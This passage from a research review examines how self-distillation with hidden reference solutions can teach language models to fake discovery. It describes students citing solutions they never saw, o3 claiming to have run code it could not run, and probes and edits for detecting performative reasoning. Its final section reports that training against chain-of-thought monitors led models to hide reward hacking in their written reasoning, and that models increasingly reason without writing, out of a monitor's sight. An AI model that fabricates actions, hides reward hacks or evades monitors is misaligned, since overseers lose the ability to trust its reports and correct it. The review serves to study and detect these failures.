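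In those experiments, the student wrote short answers with reasoning mode off. Zhang and colleagues then let it write long attempts in reasoning mode, keeping the problems, solutions and tests the same. After 50 training steps, all three versions of the solution they tried produced losses instead of gains. The same reversal occurred in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, and on the outside contests. The in-domain test had 384 problems, so its results are less affected by chance than those from a single contest.

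This explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. The students that improved had mostly written short answers during training, and those that got worse had mostly written long traces. A teacher in reasoning mode can add something to a short answer, but a student writing a long trace is already using the abilities that the teacher could pass on. The comparison doesn't identify a single cause, because the mode, the length and the share of the text that received corrections all changed together. The loss always covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which was all of a short answer but just the opening of a long trace.

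The result also counts against a simple account of fork suppression, in which pressure against words such as "wait", "but" and "check" is enough by itself to make a student worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the informed teacher lowered the probability of these words on average in both kinds of attempt, yet one kind of training helped and the other did harm.

In four training runs, they then removed or reduced this pressure by ignoring the loss wherever the student had written a marker, or by giving it less weight. Marker use changed by about 1% at most, accuracy changed by less than one point, and every interval included zero.

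This doesn't refute Kim and colleagues' penalty test, which made the markers less likely and found that this did harm. Zhang and colleagues only removed a pressure against the markers, in training on short answers, where accuracy had risen even without the change. Their change also applied only where the student had written a marker. Wherever it could have written "Wait" but continued with "So", the teacher still made "Wait" less likely. Their test does show that, for short answers, leaving the visible markers alone isn't enough to change the student's habits. Developers have since tried broader changes to the training method.

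Comparing runs stopped at different steps can also create a false result. In training on long traces, Zhang and colleagues seemed to gain about four points by extending the loss beyond the opening, but they had stopped these runs at step 25 and the original run at step 50. At the same step, the advantage was less than one point and no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Shorter text and less search

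A trained student may write less because it repeats itself less, or because it has stopped exploring and checking. The best figures for telling these apart come from Kaur and colleagues, who compared 7,200 pairs of responses from the five models before and after self-distillation. The average response shrank by 21%, from 19,395 tokens to 15,391. Backtracking words, such as "wait" and "wrong", fell from 124 to 101 per response, but only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. Verification words, such as "check" and "verify", fell more, from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens.

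So these students stopped earlier, but they backtracked almost as often per token as before. This change is much smaller than in Kim and colleagues' solution-guided responses, where the markers became two thirds rarer. Stopping earlier can still reduce the total amount of search, because a student that tries one approach every 3,000 tokens will try fewer in 15,000 tokens than in 19,000.

The effect of length on accuracy supports the same conclusion. When Kaur and colleagues capped responses at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained students did at least as well as the original models. They fell behind only at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models used the extra tokens and the trained ones often didn't. The students had become more efficient on problems that need little work but lost some of the benefit of long reasoning on harder ones.

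Brevity alone can produce part of this pattern. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a teacher that was told to be concise but was not given the solution. The student again improved under tight limits and fell below the original model under generous ones. Some of the harm attributed to privileged information may therefore come from the teacher's preference for short responses. But giving the teacher the full solution shortened responses more than the instruction did, so a teacher with the solution can favour brevity without being told to.

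These studies count words, tokens and correct answers rather than counting searches directly, and an example from Kim and colleagues shows what such counts can miss. The problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The first condition means that the two digits in each column add up to 9. The second then means that the digits in the top row add up to 8, which leaves 45 possibilities.

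After GRPO training, the model found all of this and tried several grids to test its answer. After SDPO training, it derived both conditions but forgot the second, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It also wrote "let me check", then confirmed that the sample grid in the question met the conditions, which would have been true whether the answer was 45 or 1,000.

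## Claims to evidence the student never had

Some trained students cite a document that doesn't exist. Yang and colleagues print part of a student's response to a question about whether the mean of a sample of prices is within a dollar of the population mean. The student's prompt contains no solution, but the student assumes that the sample has nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". Later it writes that the reference solution's answer is "No", notes that this contradicts its own calculation, and rechecks its work.

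The student made up the verdict and then treated it as a reason to doubt its own calculation, which is a form of self-delusion. It also claimed to have read something it never saw, which makes this the most direct evidence of pretence in work on self-distillation.

### How often students cite a missing source

Yang and colleagues tracked leakage over 100 training steps. The number of leaks rose throughout, even though accuracy had peaked by step 20. They don't explain which phrases they counted as leaks or how they searched for them, so the upward trend is more informative than the counts.

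Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCuR*, use a simpler count. They trained models to answer questions about images, with a teacher whose prompt contained a passage labelled "[Hint]". One question shows two chords crossing inside a circle and asks for a missing length. The hint names the theorem to use and the two products to set equal, while the student gets only the picture and the question. In other runs, the hint merely described what the picture shows. For each epoch of 55 training steps, they counted the student's attempts that contained the word "Hint". These are the results for a student with 8 billion parameters:

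| Teacher | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, with a hint about the method | 38 | 183 | 2,447 | 3,628 | 3,743 |
| Same model, with a description of the picture | 28 | 39 | 103 | 1,125 | 2,424 |
| Larger model, with no hint | 26 | 22 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Larger model, with a description of the picture | 25 | 40 | 38 | 32 | 44 |

In the last epoch of the first run, the word appeared about 12 times in each affected attempt. In the run without hints it stayed rare, so students don't start writing about hints just because a teacher scores their text. But the last row shows that a hint in the teacher's prompt isn't enough to cause a large increase either. A larger teacher may be better at using a hint without mentioning it, though Tian and colleagues don't test this.

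### Copying the prompt's wording

The phrase "the reference solution" clearly comes from the standard teacher prompt in Zhao and colleagues' method, which *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reprints. The prompt introduces the hidden text as "a reference solution to this problem" and refers to it again in the instructions. These forbid the teacher from copying or paraphrasing the solution, but not from mentioning it.

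This wording is the same for every problem, so the student can learn it by imitating the averaged teacher, without storing any solution. Only the next words, such as "says No", depend on the actual solution, and the student has to make those up.

Tian and colleagues' second row supports this explanation. A description of the picture contains almost nothing that the student couldn't get from the picture itself, yet the student still learned to write about hints. It learned this later than the student whose teacher had hints about the method, which suggests that the content of the hint matters too. But the student in the second row also had an extra component for extracting information from images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the content.

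A cleaner test would keep the prompt's wording and change only the solution. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* does this to study accuracy, putting the right solution, a shuffled one or none in the same template. If students trained with the empty template cited the reference solution just as often, the wording would be responsible. Until someone counts false citations in such runs, the evidence shows that informed teachers can cause them, but not that the students have stored the solutions.

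The word "leakage" can hide this distinction. *DemoPSD* uses it for shortcuts that depend on the answer, and measures leakage by the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution. A stock phrase that the teacher writes regardless of the solution is not leakage by that definition.

### Narrowing the teacher's signal

Yang and colleagues also tested whether students leak less when they learn from only part of the teacher's output. In one variant, the student learned only from the teacher's most likely token, instead of from the probabilities of all possible tokens. In another, it learned only from the teacher's probability for the student's own most likely token.

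Leakage rose in all three cases, and was worst with the teacher's most likely token and mildest with the student's. Accuracy also fell faster where leakage was stronger. Yang and colleagues had predicted that every variant would leak, because in each one the hidden solution still influences the direction of the updates. Their proposed alternative, RLSD, removes that influence.

Their explanation for the order is less convincing. They attribute it to "leakage bandwidth", the number of tokens through which information about the solution can enter an update. But ordinary self-distillation has the widest bandwidth and didn't leak the most. To account for this, they add that a single token chosen by the teacher concentrates the hidden information.

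Simple exaggeration of the teacher's habits would also explain the result. If the teacher would write "reference" with probability 0.6 at some point, ordinary training moves the student's probability towards 0.6, while training on the teacher's top choice moves it towards 1.

None of this shows that false citations cause the loss of accuracy. In the main comparison, the self-distilled model still averaged 52.5% on five benchmarks, against 51.5% for the untrained model. *CEPO* (2026) reports that two self-distillation methods scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks, and presents this as confirmation of leakage. But accuracy can also fall because a student writes less or stops too early, so measuring accuracy can't replace counting the false citations in the student's output.

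### Why leakage did not grow in a tool-use task

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found no such growth. They trained models on τ-Bench, a customer service simulation in which the model calls tools to look up and change orders. The privileged information came from a larger model's successful runs and was either the full tool calls, only the tool names, or a hint that the model in training had written from the run.

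They flagged any run that contained one of ten terms, including "privileged information", "secret", "correct tool calls" and "hint". During training, the share of flagged runs rose with all three kinds of information. But when they tested Qwen3-8B without the information, the share did not rise meaningfully over 300 training steps.

The two results are compatible because the flagged training runs came from a teacher with the information in its prompt. When that teacher wrote "hint", there was a hint. The model learned to mention the information when it was present, and this habit did not carry over to prompts without it. Several other differences between the experiments could also matter:

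| | Yang and colleagues | Penaloza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering questions about images | Serving customers with tools |
| Who wrote the training text | The student, without the solution | The teacher, with the information |
| What training rewarded | Matching the informed teacher | Completing the task, while teacher and student stayed close |
| Hidden information | A full reasoning trace | Tool calls or a hint |
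| Penalty for telltale words | None reported | 0.1 for each occurrence |

The most important difference is probably the training method. Yang and colleagues' student was not given a solution, but training pushed it towards the words of a model that was. Penaloza and colleagues' main method, π-Distill, can train the teacher, the student or both, and the two share parameters. When it trains the student on the teacher's runs, it weights the reward for each token by the student's probability divided by the teacher's. If the teacher writes "hint" with probability 0.5 and the student would do so with probability 0.001, the weight is 0.002. This weighting reduces the pressure to copy such words but doesn't remove it, because a separate term still pulls the student towards the teacher.

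The task itself may also help. An agent that needs a customer's order number can get it from a tool, but if it invents a hint instead, it will probably fail and lose the reward.

The penalty for telltale words is a less likely explanation because it reduced the share of flagged training runs only slightly and had no noticeable effect on task performance. Still, Penaloza and colleagues used it in their final experiments, and no comparison changes only one of these factors.

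### What counting phrases can miss

Searching for a list of phrases can produce false alarms. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a paper on training models to propose research ideas, searched for references to hidden grading criteria, such as "the rubric says", and also checked 50 outputs by hand for each of six prompting strategies. Most of the remaining matches were harmless, and five of the strategies had true leakage rates of about 0% to 2%.

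A low count can also be misleading. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) took 197 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. They used guidance based on the reference solutions to help the model continue its failed attempts. When the guided model wrote freely, its continuations contained 25 telltale phrases on average. The average fell to 0.02 when it could choose only tokens to which the unguided model gave a probability above 2%.

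They also used a variant of Peng and colleagues' probabilistic anchoring, which measures how much a trace raises the probability of the reference solution. On the 60 problems that both versions solved, the measure fell only from 8.4% to 5.6%, so two thirds of the measured connection to the solution remained even though the phrases had nearly vanished. As with Peng and colleagues' traces, some of that connection may be legitimate.

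Training on text full of such phrases doesn't always ruin a model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces from a method called Hinted Decode, then continued with reinforcement learning. The traces averaged 39 telltale phrases each. The model's best average score on three math contests was 62.8%, compared with 61.9% for reinforcement learning alone. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the trained model still cited hints it hadn't been given.

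### Facts the student does not know

A demonstrator can also rely on facts without mentioning any source. Leo Gao's 2021 post on miscalibrated behaviour cloning, the source of the earlier calculator example, applies here too, because the student copies the demonstrator's confidence without having the facts.

Suppose that people who know when various towns were founded always answer questions about them with "It was founded in" and the right year. A student that doesn't know the year for a new town might reasonably spread its probability evenly over 100 years. But it still writes "It was founded in" and picks a year, which is wrong 99 times out of 100. It doesn't write "I don't know", because the demonstrators never had to.

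John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. Training on a correct answer teaches the student to report what it knows if it already knows the fact, but to make up an answer if it doesn't. If a demonstrator writes "I don't know" when the student does know, the student learns to withhold knowledge. Choosing the right training answer therefore requires knowing what the student knows. Schulman pointed out that the same problem arises when a model is trained on a stronger model's answers.

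Gekhman and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then varied the share of unknown facts in its fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of this loss of accuracy.

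This could mean the model had learned to guess, or that new facts had interfered with old ones. Another experiment supports the first explanation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", longer training did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model did answer.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions. The models tended to respond to new unfamiliar questions the way they had learned to respond to the unfamiliar ones in training.

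*FLAME* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer match to privileged information. A model wrote more accurate biographies when it could see retrieved documents. But a student trained on those biographies, without the documents, was less accurate than one trained on biographies the model had written from memory.

These experiments show that demonstrations containing facts the model doesn't know can cause it to make false statements, but not how much this contributes to the problem in widely used models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point to two other causes. Models make errors on facts that appear only rarely in their original training text, and most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score.

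### Actions that never happened

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it said that it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". In another, it gave a large number and said that it had used a program to test that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error.

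These claims meet the definition of faked discovery, because the model credits its answer to a check that never took place. Transluce found them more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its ordinary chat models, and proposed several explanations:

- The models had learned to use tools in training and carried on as if they still had them.
- Reinforcement learning had rewarded correct answers but had given the models little reason to admit that they couldn't do something.
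- The models could not see their reasoning from earlier turns of the conversation. When a user asked how they had reached an answer, they had no record to consult and invented a plausible account.

Privileged demonstrations are another possible explanation for such claims. A programmer who writes "I ran this and it printed 42" usually has a computer and has run the code. A model that learns from such sentences may write them without having a computer or running anything. Transluce's first explanation is similar, except that the model imitates its own earlier text, written when it had a tool for running code and "I ran the code" was true.

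The other two explanations don't require an informed demonstrator. A reward for correct answers can leave false claims without a penalty, whoever wrote the original examples. The missing record of earlier reasoning is only an analogy, because the model lacks information about its own past rather than about what a demonstrator knew. Transluce did not retrain the model to test which explanation was right.

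When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested for related behaviour by removing the images from a set of questions about charts and checking whether models still answered as if they could see them. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary use, the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

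OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. The improvement fits the explanation that earlier training gave models too little reason to admit failure. But the two models differ in many other ways, and a reward for honesty could also suppress a habit the model first learned from human writing.

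## How faked discovery could be detected

OpenAI could tell that o3 was inventing image details because OpenAI had removed the images. But when a model writes that it tried three substitutions and only the second worked, the text may be the only record of the attempts. A test for faked discovery has to determine whether the search took place and whether the result depended on it. Researchers have tried editing the text, reading the model's internal state, and checking whether longer searches lead to better answers.

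### Editing the written reasoning

If a conclusion rests on a piece of reasoning, damaging the reasoning should change the conclusion. Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut traces short and asked for the answer at once, inserted mistakes, reworded the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. The answer changed in some cases but not in others. In the same year, Turpin and colleagues instead biased the prompt towards one option. Models often chose that option and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the bias.

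Each kind of edit tests something different:

- Cutting the trace short shows whether the model could already give its answer at that point.
- Inserting a mistake shows whether later steps use earlier ones.
- Rewording shows whether the model relies on the meaning of the text or on its exact words.
- Reversing the result of a written check shows whether the model would have dropped its answer if the check had failed.

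The last edit is the most direct test for faked discovery.

Edits to a trace can also mislead, because they insert words the model would not have written. Tsui's experiments, described earlier, showed that models often fail to correct an error in their own reply that they would correct in a user's message. A conclusion that changes after an edit may therefore show only that the model relies on text presented as its own. Newer tests add comparisons to address this. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, stops the model at a point of conflict in its reasoning, then varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it gets help from a separate search for candidate answers. This design can distinguish a model that is stuck on its earlier text from one that cannot produce new candidate answers.

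### Models trained to reason after the fact

To test a detector, researchers need cases where they already know the truth. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, created such cases by training models to have particular defects. The three kinds of puzzle they used were finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating with dates and business days, and finding the largest connected area of 1s in a grid. A small model solved 15% to 18% of these without written reasoning and over 92% with it, so the puzzles normally require written reasoning.

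They fine-tuned copies of an open reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 examples of each puzzle. One copy learned from ordinary reasoning and served as the healthy comparison. The others had these defects:

- The after-the-fact model had the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write out the usual reasoning anyway.
- The coded model learned to write its reasoning in a fixed code that replaced numbers and key words with other words.
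- The internalised model learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle and then give the right answer to the one in its prompt.

Liu and colleagues then measured how much each model depended on its text. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and p′ the probability that it gives the same answer after an edit. Their first metric, Necessity, removes the reasoning altogether:

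Necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.25, Necessity is 0.86. If it makes no difference, Necessity is 0. The second metric, Substantivity, uses the same formula but replaces the reasoning with text of the same length about another puzzle. For the third, Paraphrasability, another model rewords the reasoning. The score is 0 if rewording doesn't lower the probability and negative if it does.

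The formula exaggerates small changes near certainty. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a Necessity of 0.83, almost as high as in the first example, even though the model still gives the same answer nine times out of ten when it does no reasoning. The raw probabilities are therefore worth reading alongside the scores.

Each metric detected the defect it was designed for. As training went on, Necessity increasingly separated the after-the-fact model from the healthy one, Paraphrasability exposed the coded model, and Substantivity exposed the internalised one. But Paraphrasability's signal was strongest early in training and then weakened, most visibly on the grid puzzle. Substantivity should have given the coded model about the same score as the healthy one, but the coded model's score ended up too high on one puzzle and too low on another. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train the coded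 and internalised models without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the irregular scores.

The after-the-fact model still had the answer in its prompt during the test, which is the larger problem with applying the result to students trained on hindsight. The model's low Necessity shows that a model can copy an answer it can see, but a student trained on such traces is given only the question.

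Suppose this student picks one of three substitutions at random and writes that it has tried them all. With the text in place, it gives its chosen answer with probability 0.99. Without the text, it has to pick again and makes the same choice a third of the time. Its Necessity is 0.98, which looks healthy even though the student did no searching. The answer depends on the text only because the text contains the guess. Necessity can therefore detect a model that already has the answer, but not one that treats its own guess as a finding.

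### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions often need several steps of reasoning.

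At many points in each trace, they compared three ways of finding out the answer:

1. The probe predicted it from the activations so far. A simple probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that combines information from the whole text up to that point.
2. They cut the trace and made the model answer immediately.
3. A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

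If the first two methods find the answer long before the monitor does, the model could already have answered but kept writing as if it were still working it out. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

The measure compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise during a trace. A value near 0 means that the two rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind the probe on the harder questions too. Model size also mattered, since the same question can require real work from a small model and none from a large one. On the recall questions, the probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, but for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the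 second half of the trace.

A model may still be testing an answer after a probe can read it, so finding the answer early doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is fake. Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. On the recall questions, then, most of the text after that point did little to improve the answers.

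Their results are also evidence that not all backtracking is a mannerism. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. However, it was unclear whether they occurred at the same point in the response as the shift. "Wait" may indicate that the model is unsure about a question without showing where the prediction changed.

An early readout of a student's internal state may not detect an untested guess. The state may not favour any of the three substitutions until the student names one, because the choice comes from randomly sampling the next word. It would be more useful to track when the probe's confidence rises. If confidence jumps when the student names a substitution and stays level during the check that follows, the check probably contributed nothing. If confidence rises only once the calculation has worked out, the check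 contributed something. This comparison needs problems where choosing a method and testing it are separate steps, unlike most multiple-choice questions.

### Whether longer traces mean more work

Researchers can test whether a model's effort matches a problem's difficulty without access to the model's activations. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They used 500,000 mazes with complete records of A*, a standard search program that repeatedly explores the most promising square found so far. The number of operations A* needs measures each maze's difficulty exactly.

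The model solved 80% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and the length of its traces roughly tracked that of the A* records. On mazes from one very different generator, the two lengths were no longer related. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path only five times. On some of the easiest of these grids, it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit without finding a path.

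The demonstrations here were records of real searches, and the student had all the information A* had. Even so, the student seems to have learned mostly what a trace looks like for a familiar kind of maze. This limits the encouraging result from Countdown, because training on real searches can teach a student to search on similar problems without preparing it for different ones.

The long traces on empty grids are not necessarily a pretence. An empty grid is trivial for a person but unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model may have searched for a solution and failed. The experiment shows that length is a poor measure of effort, and Palod and colleagues warn against treating it as one. A better guide is whether the extra text improves the answer.

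### Whether reflection changes the answer

Many reasoning models keep writing after they first reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what this extra text achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems, and used another model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer. People checked a sample of these points and judged 94% to be correctly identified.

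More than 90% of the reflections kept the previous answer, right or wrong. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Real checking can also produce a high rate of confirmation. If a model's first answer is right 90% of the time and careful checking catches half of its errors, 95 checks in 100 will leave the answer unchanged. But Kang and colleagues also found a high rate of confirmation on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the models' accuracy on a single attempt ranged from about 30% to 80%. The models gave many wrong answers, and reflection seldom corrected them. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what a useful check would require.

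Kang and colleagues tested what students learn from text full of reflection. They took successful traces that reached the right answer more than six times and made six versions, cutting the traces at the first through sixth candidate answers. They trained two models on each version, keeping every version at 28 million tokens. Students trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

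So the students didn't learn much about correcting errors from watching others check their work. They did get better at solving problems, perhaps because a trace that returns to a problem several times shows several ways to solve it, as Kang and colleagues suggest. Training that was useful for other reasons can therefore produce a habit of checking that hardly ever finds a mistake.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also reports that checks after an answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning. It looks at 62 cases in which one of two reasoning models failed to correct a wrong first answer. When researchers cut the trace after the wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy, it corrected some of these answers. In those cases the model could find the error but hadn't done so in its ordinary reflection.

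Changes of strategy partway through a trace, often called "aha" moments, are less common than famous examples suggest. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) analysed more than a million traces from models in reinforcement learning, using GPT-4o to identify changes of strategy, and found them in 6.3% of traces. For the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), 2.6% of attempts with a change were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without one.

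These last two figures make the changes look worse than they are. They combine math problems and crossword clues with a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved and in which it changed strategy by far the most often. On math alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the model changes strategy when an attempt is already going wrong. This would fit Boppana and colleagues' finding that backtracking accompanies real shifts in the model's predictions.

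In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro added a sentence telling the same model to reconsider and had it try again. Accuracy on math rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 51,000 wrong answers became right and 24,000 right answers became wrong. Random changes would not have favoured correct answers so strongly. Every wording they tried asked the model to reconsider, so the gain could just as easily have come from the extra attempt. Even so, reconsidering can help a model that gains little from the changes it makes unprompted.

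### A test with forty problems

These detection methods are more informative in combination, as an example with 40 new problems can show. Each problem has four approaches that look equally plausible, but only one is valid, and a calculation can check whether a given approach works. For instance, a problem might list four three-digit primes and ask which one divides a certain twelve-digit number. Dividing the number by the chosen prime shows whether the choice was correct.

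A model that asserts a choice without testing it will get 25% of the problems right on average, or 10 of the 40. It will score between 5 and 15 in about 96% of runs, and 18 or more in about one run in 200. A model that tests the candidates correctly will get all 40 right.

The score also shows how much testing took place. If a model tests one candidate and picks at random from the other three when it fails, its chance of success is

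1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2.

Each further test adds another quarter:

| Candidates the model can test | Expected score if it really tests them | Expected score if it only writes that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 |

A researcher can therefore give the model room for one, two or three tests and see whether the score rises. If the model's output reports three tests on every problem but the score is 12, either most of the reports must be false or the calculations must be worthless. Reading the divisions would show which. Forty problems are too few to detect occasional testing, because a model that tests properly on one problem in ten would score 13 on average, which luck alone could easily produce.

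The second part of the test reverses a written check. Where the model has written that a prime divides the number exactly, the researcher changes the calculation so that it leaves a remainder, changes the verdict to match, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. An edit of similar length to an unimportant sentence serves as a control, since any disturbance might change the outcome. The two results together suggest different explanations:

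| Score | After the reversed check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | The model keeps its choice | It guessed, and the check was decoration |
| About 10 | The model changes its choice | It follows whatever verdict is written, but its verdicts don't come from real divisions |
| About 40 | The model changes its choice, or repeats the division and corrects the verdict | The written search produced the answer |
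| About 40 | The model keeps its choice without repeating the division | The answer came from memory, from a clue in the question or from unwritten work |

The second row describes a self-deluded student. Its answer follows its own sentence "this one works" and changes when that sentence is reversed, so the student would pass the reversal test and only its low score reveals the problem. In the last row, the score is perfect, and only the reversal test shows that the answer did not come from the written check. If the text presents that check as the source of the answer, the discovery is still faked, even though the answer is right.

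The researcher can also test the check itself by changing the twelve-digit number so that a different prime divides it. A real check should then give a different verdict, while a fake one will still pass whichever prime the model names.

### Searches that leave no text

The main objection to all text-based tests is that a model may search without writing the search down, in which case its trace is weak evidence of how it found its answer.

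Recent models make this objection stronger. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of new models at the UK AI Security Institute, many of the properties that make it possible to catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One of these is that models need to write their reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

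OpenAI found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture increase how much a model can do without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers in a loop, like Huginn-0125. If the report is right, the argument that long chains of reasoning must pass through written text is weaker for GPT-6 Astra.

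The objection does not help a model that scores 10 out of 40. Such a model has found nothing by any kind of search, written or silent, so its claim to have found the answer by testing is false either way. The objection matters only when the score is high, and then it is possible to measure how much the model can do silently:

1. Ask for the answers to the 40 problems with no written reasoning.
2. Ask again after a passage of unrelated text, as long as the model's usual trace. This gives the model the same number of processing steps but no written working.
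3. Compare both scores with the score when the model writes its own reasoning.

If the three scores are 10, 10 and 40, the content of the model's text improves its score. If the model scores 40 without writing, the problems are too easy to show where the search takes place, and the researcher has to use longer numbers until that score falls to about 10. Liu and colleagues chose their puzzles on the same principle. For the newest models, the calculations may need to be very long.

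Liu and colleagues point out that some models may do worse under this control simply because they haven't seen anything like a ban on reasoning or a page of irrelevant text in training. A high silent score shows that the model can do without the text, but a low one is weaker evidence that it can't, because the unfamiliar input may have lowered the score.

### Training against a detector

Developers may be tempted to use a working detector in training by penalising every trace it flags. This can remove the sign the detector looks for but leave the behaviour in place. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* used one model to read another's reasoning and catch reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Light use of this method produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But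 according to Liu and colleagues' summary of the work, directly penalising bad thoughts led models to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), described a similar case. Google examined an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

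This kind of pressure can make a model less likely to mention a hack without making it less likely to hack. In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the pressure caused the decline in the first run. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so its exact figures may not carry over to other models. Still, a monitor that relied only on what the model wrote in that run would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

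A penalty on faked discovery could fail in the same way. If training punishes "I have checked this" whenever a monitor finds no check, the student can learn to do the check, leave out the claim, or fake the check more convincingly. Leaving out the claim would make the text more honest, but the student would still be guessing. A more convincing fake would be worse than the original because readers would find it harder to recognise.

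*Drop the Act* (2026) trains a model using a probe that estimates the probability that each step of a trace is performative. The probe reads the activations of an unchanged copy of the model as that copy processes the text, so the trained model cannot lower the probe's estimates just by altering its own activations. But it can still learn to write text that the probe fails to flag. The main measure of success comes from the same frozen probe, so a better score could mean that the model pretends less or that it has learned wording the probe misses. A test that played no part in the training, such as scores on new problems and reversed checks, could show which explanation is right.

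## Using a known answer without teaching pretence

Developers can change how they use the known answer in training instead of penalising text that looks like pretence. The argument that hindsight teaches faked discovery rests on four assumptions: the demonstrator uses information the student lacks, training rewards the student for matching the demonstrator, the student can't recover the information, and nothing else penalises the unsupported step. Each method below weakens at least one of these assumptions but has drawbacks.

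### Imitating only where the student can follow

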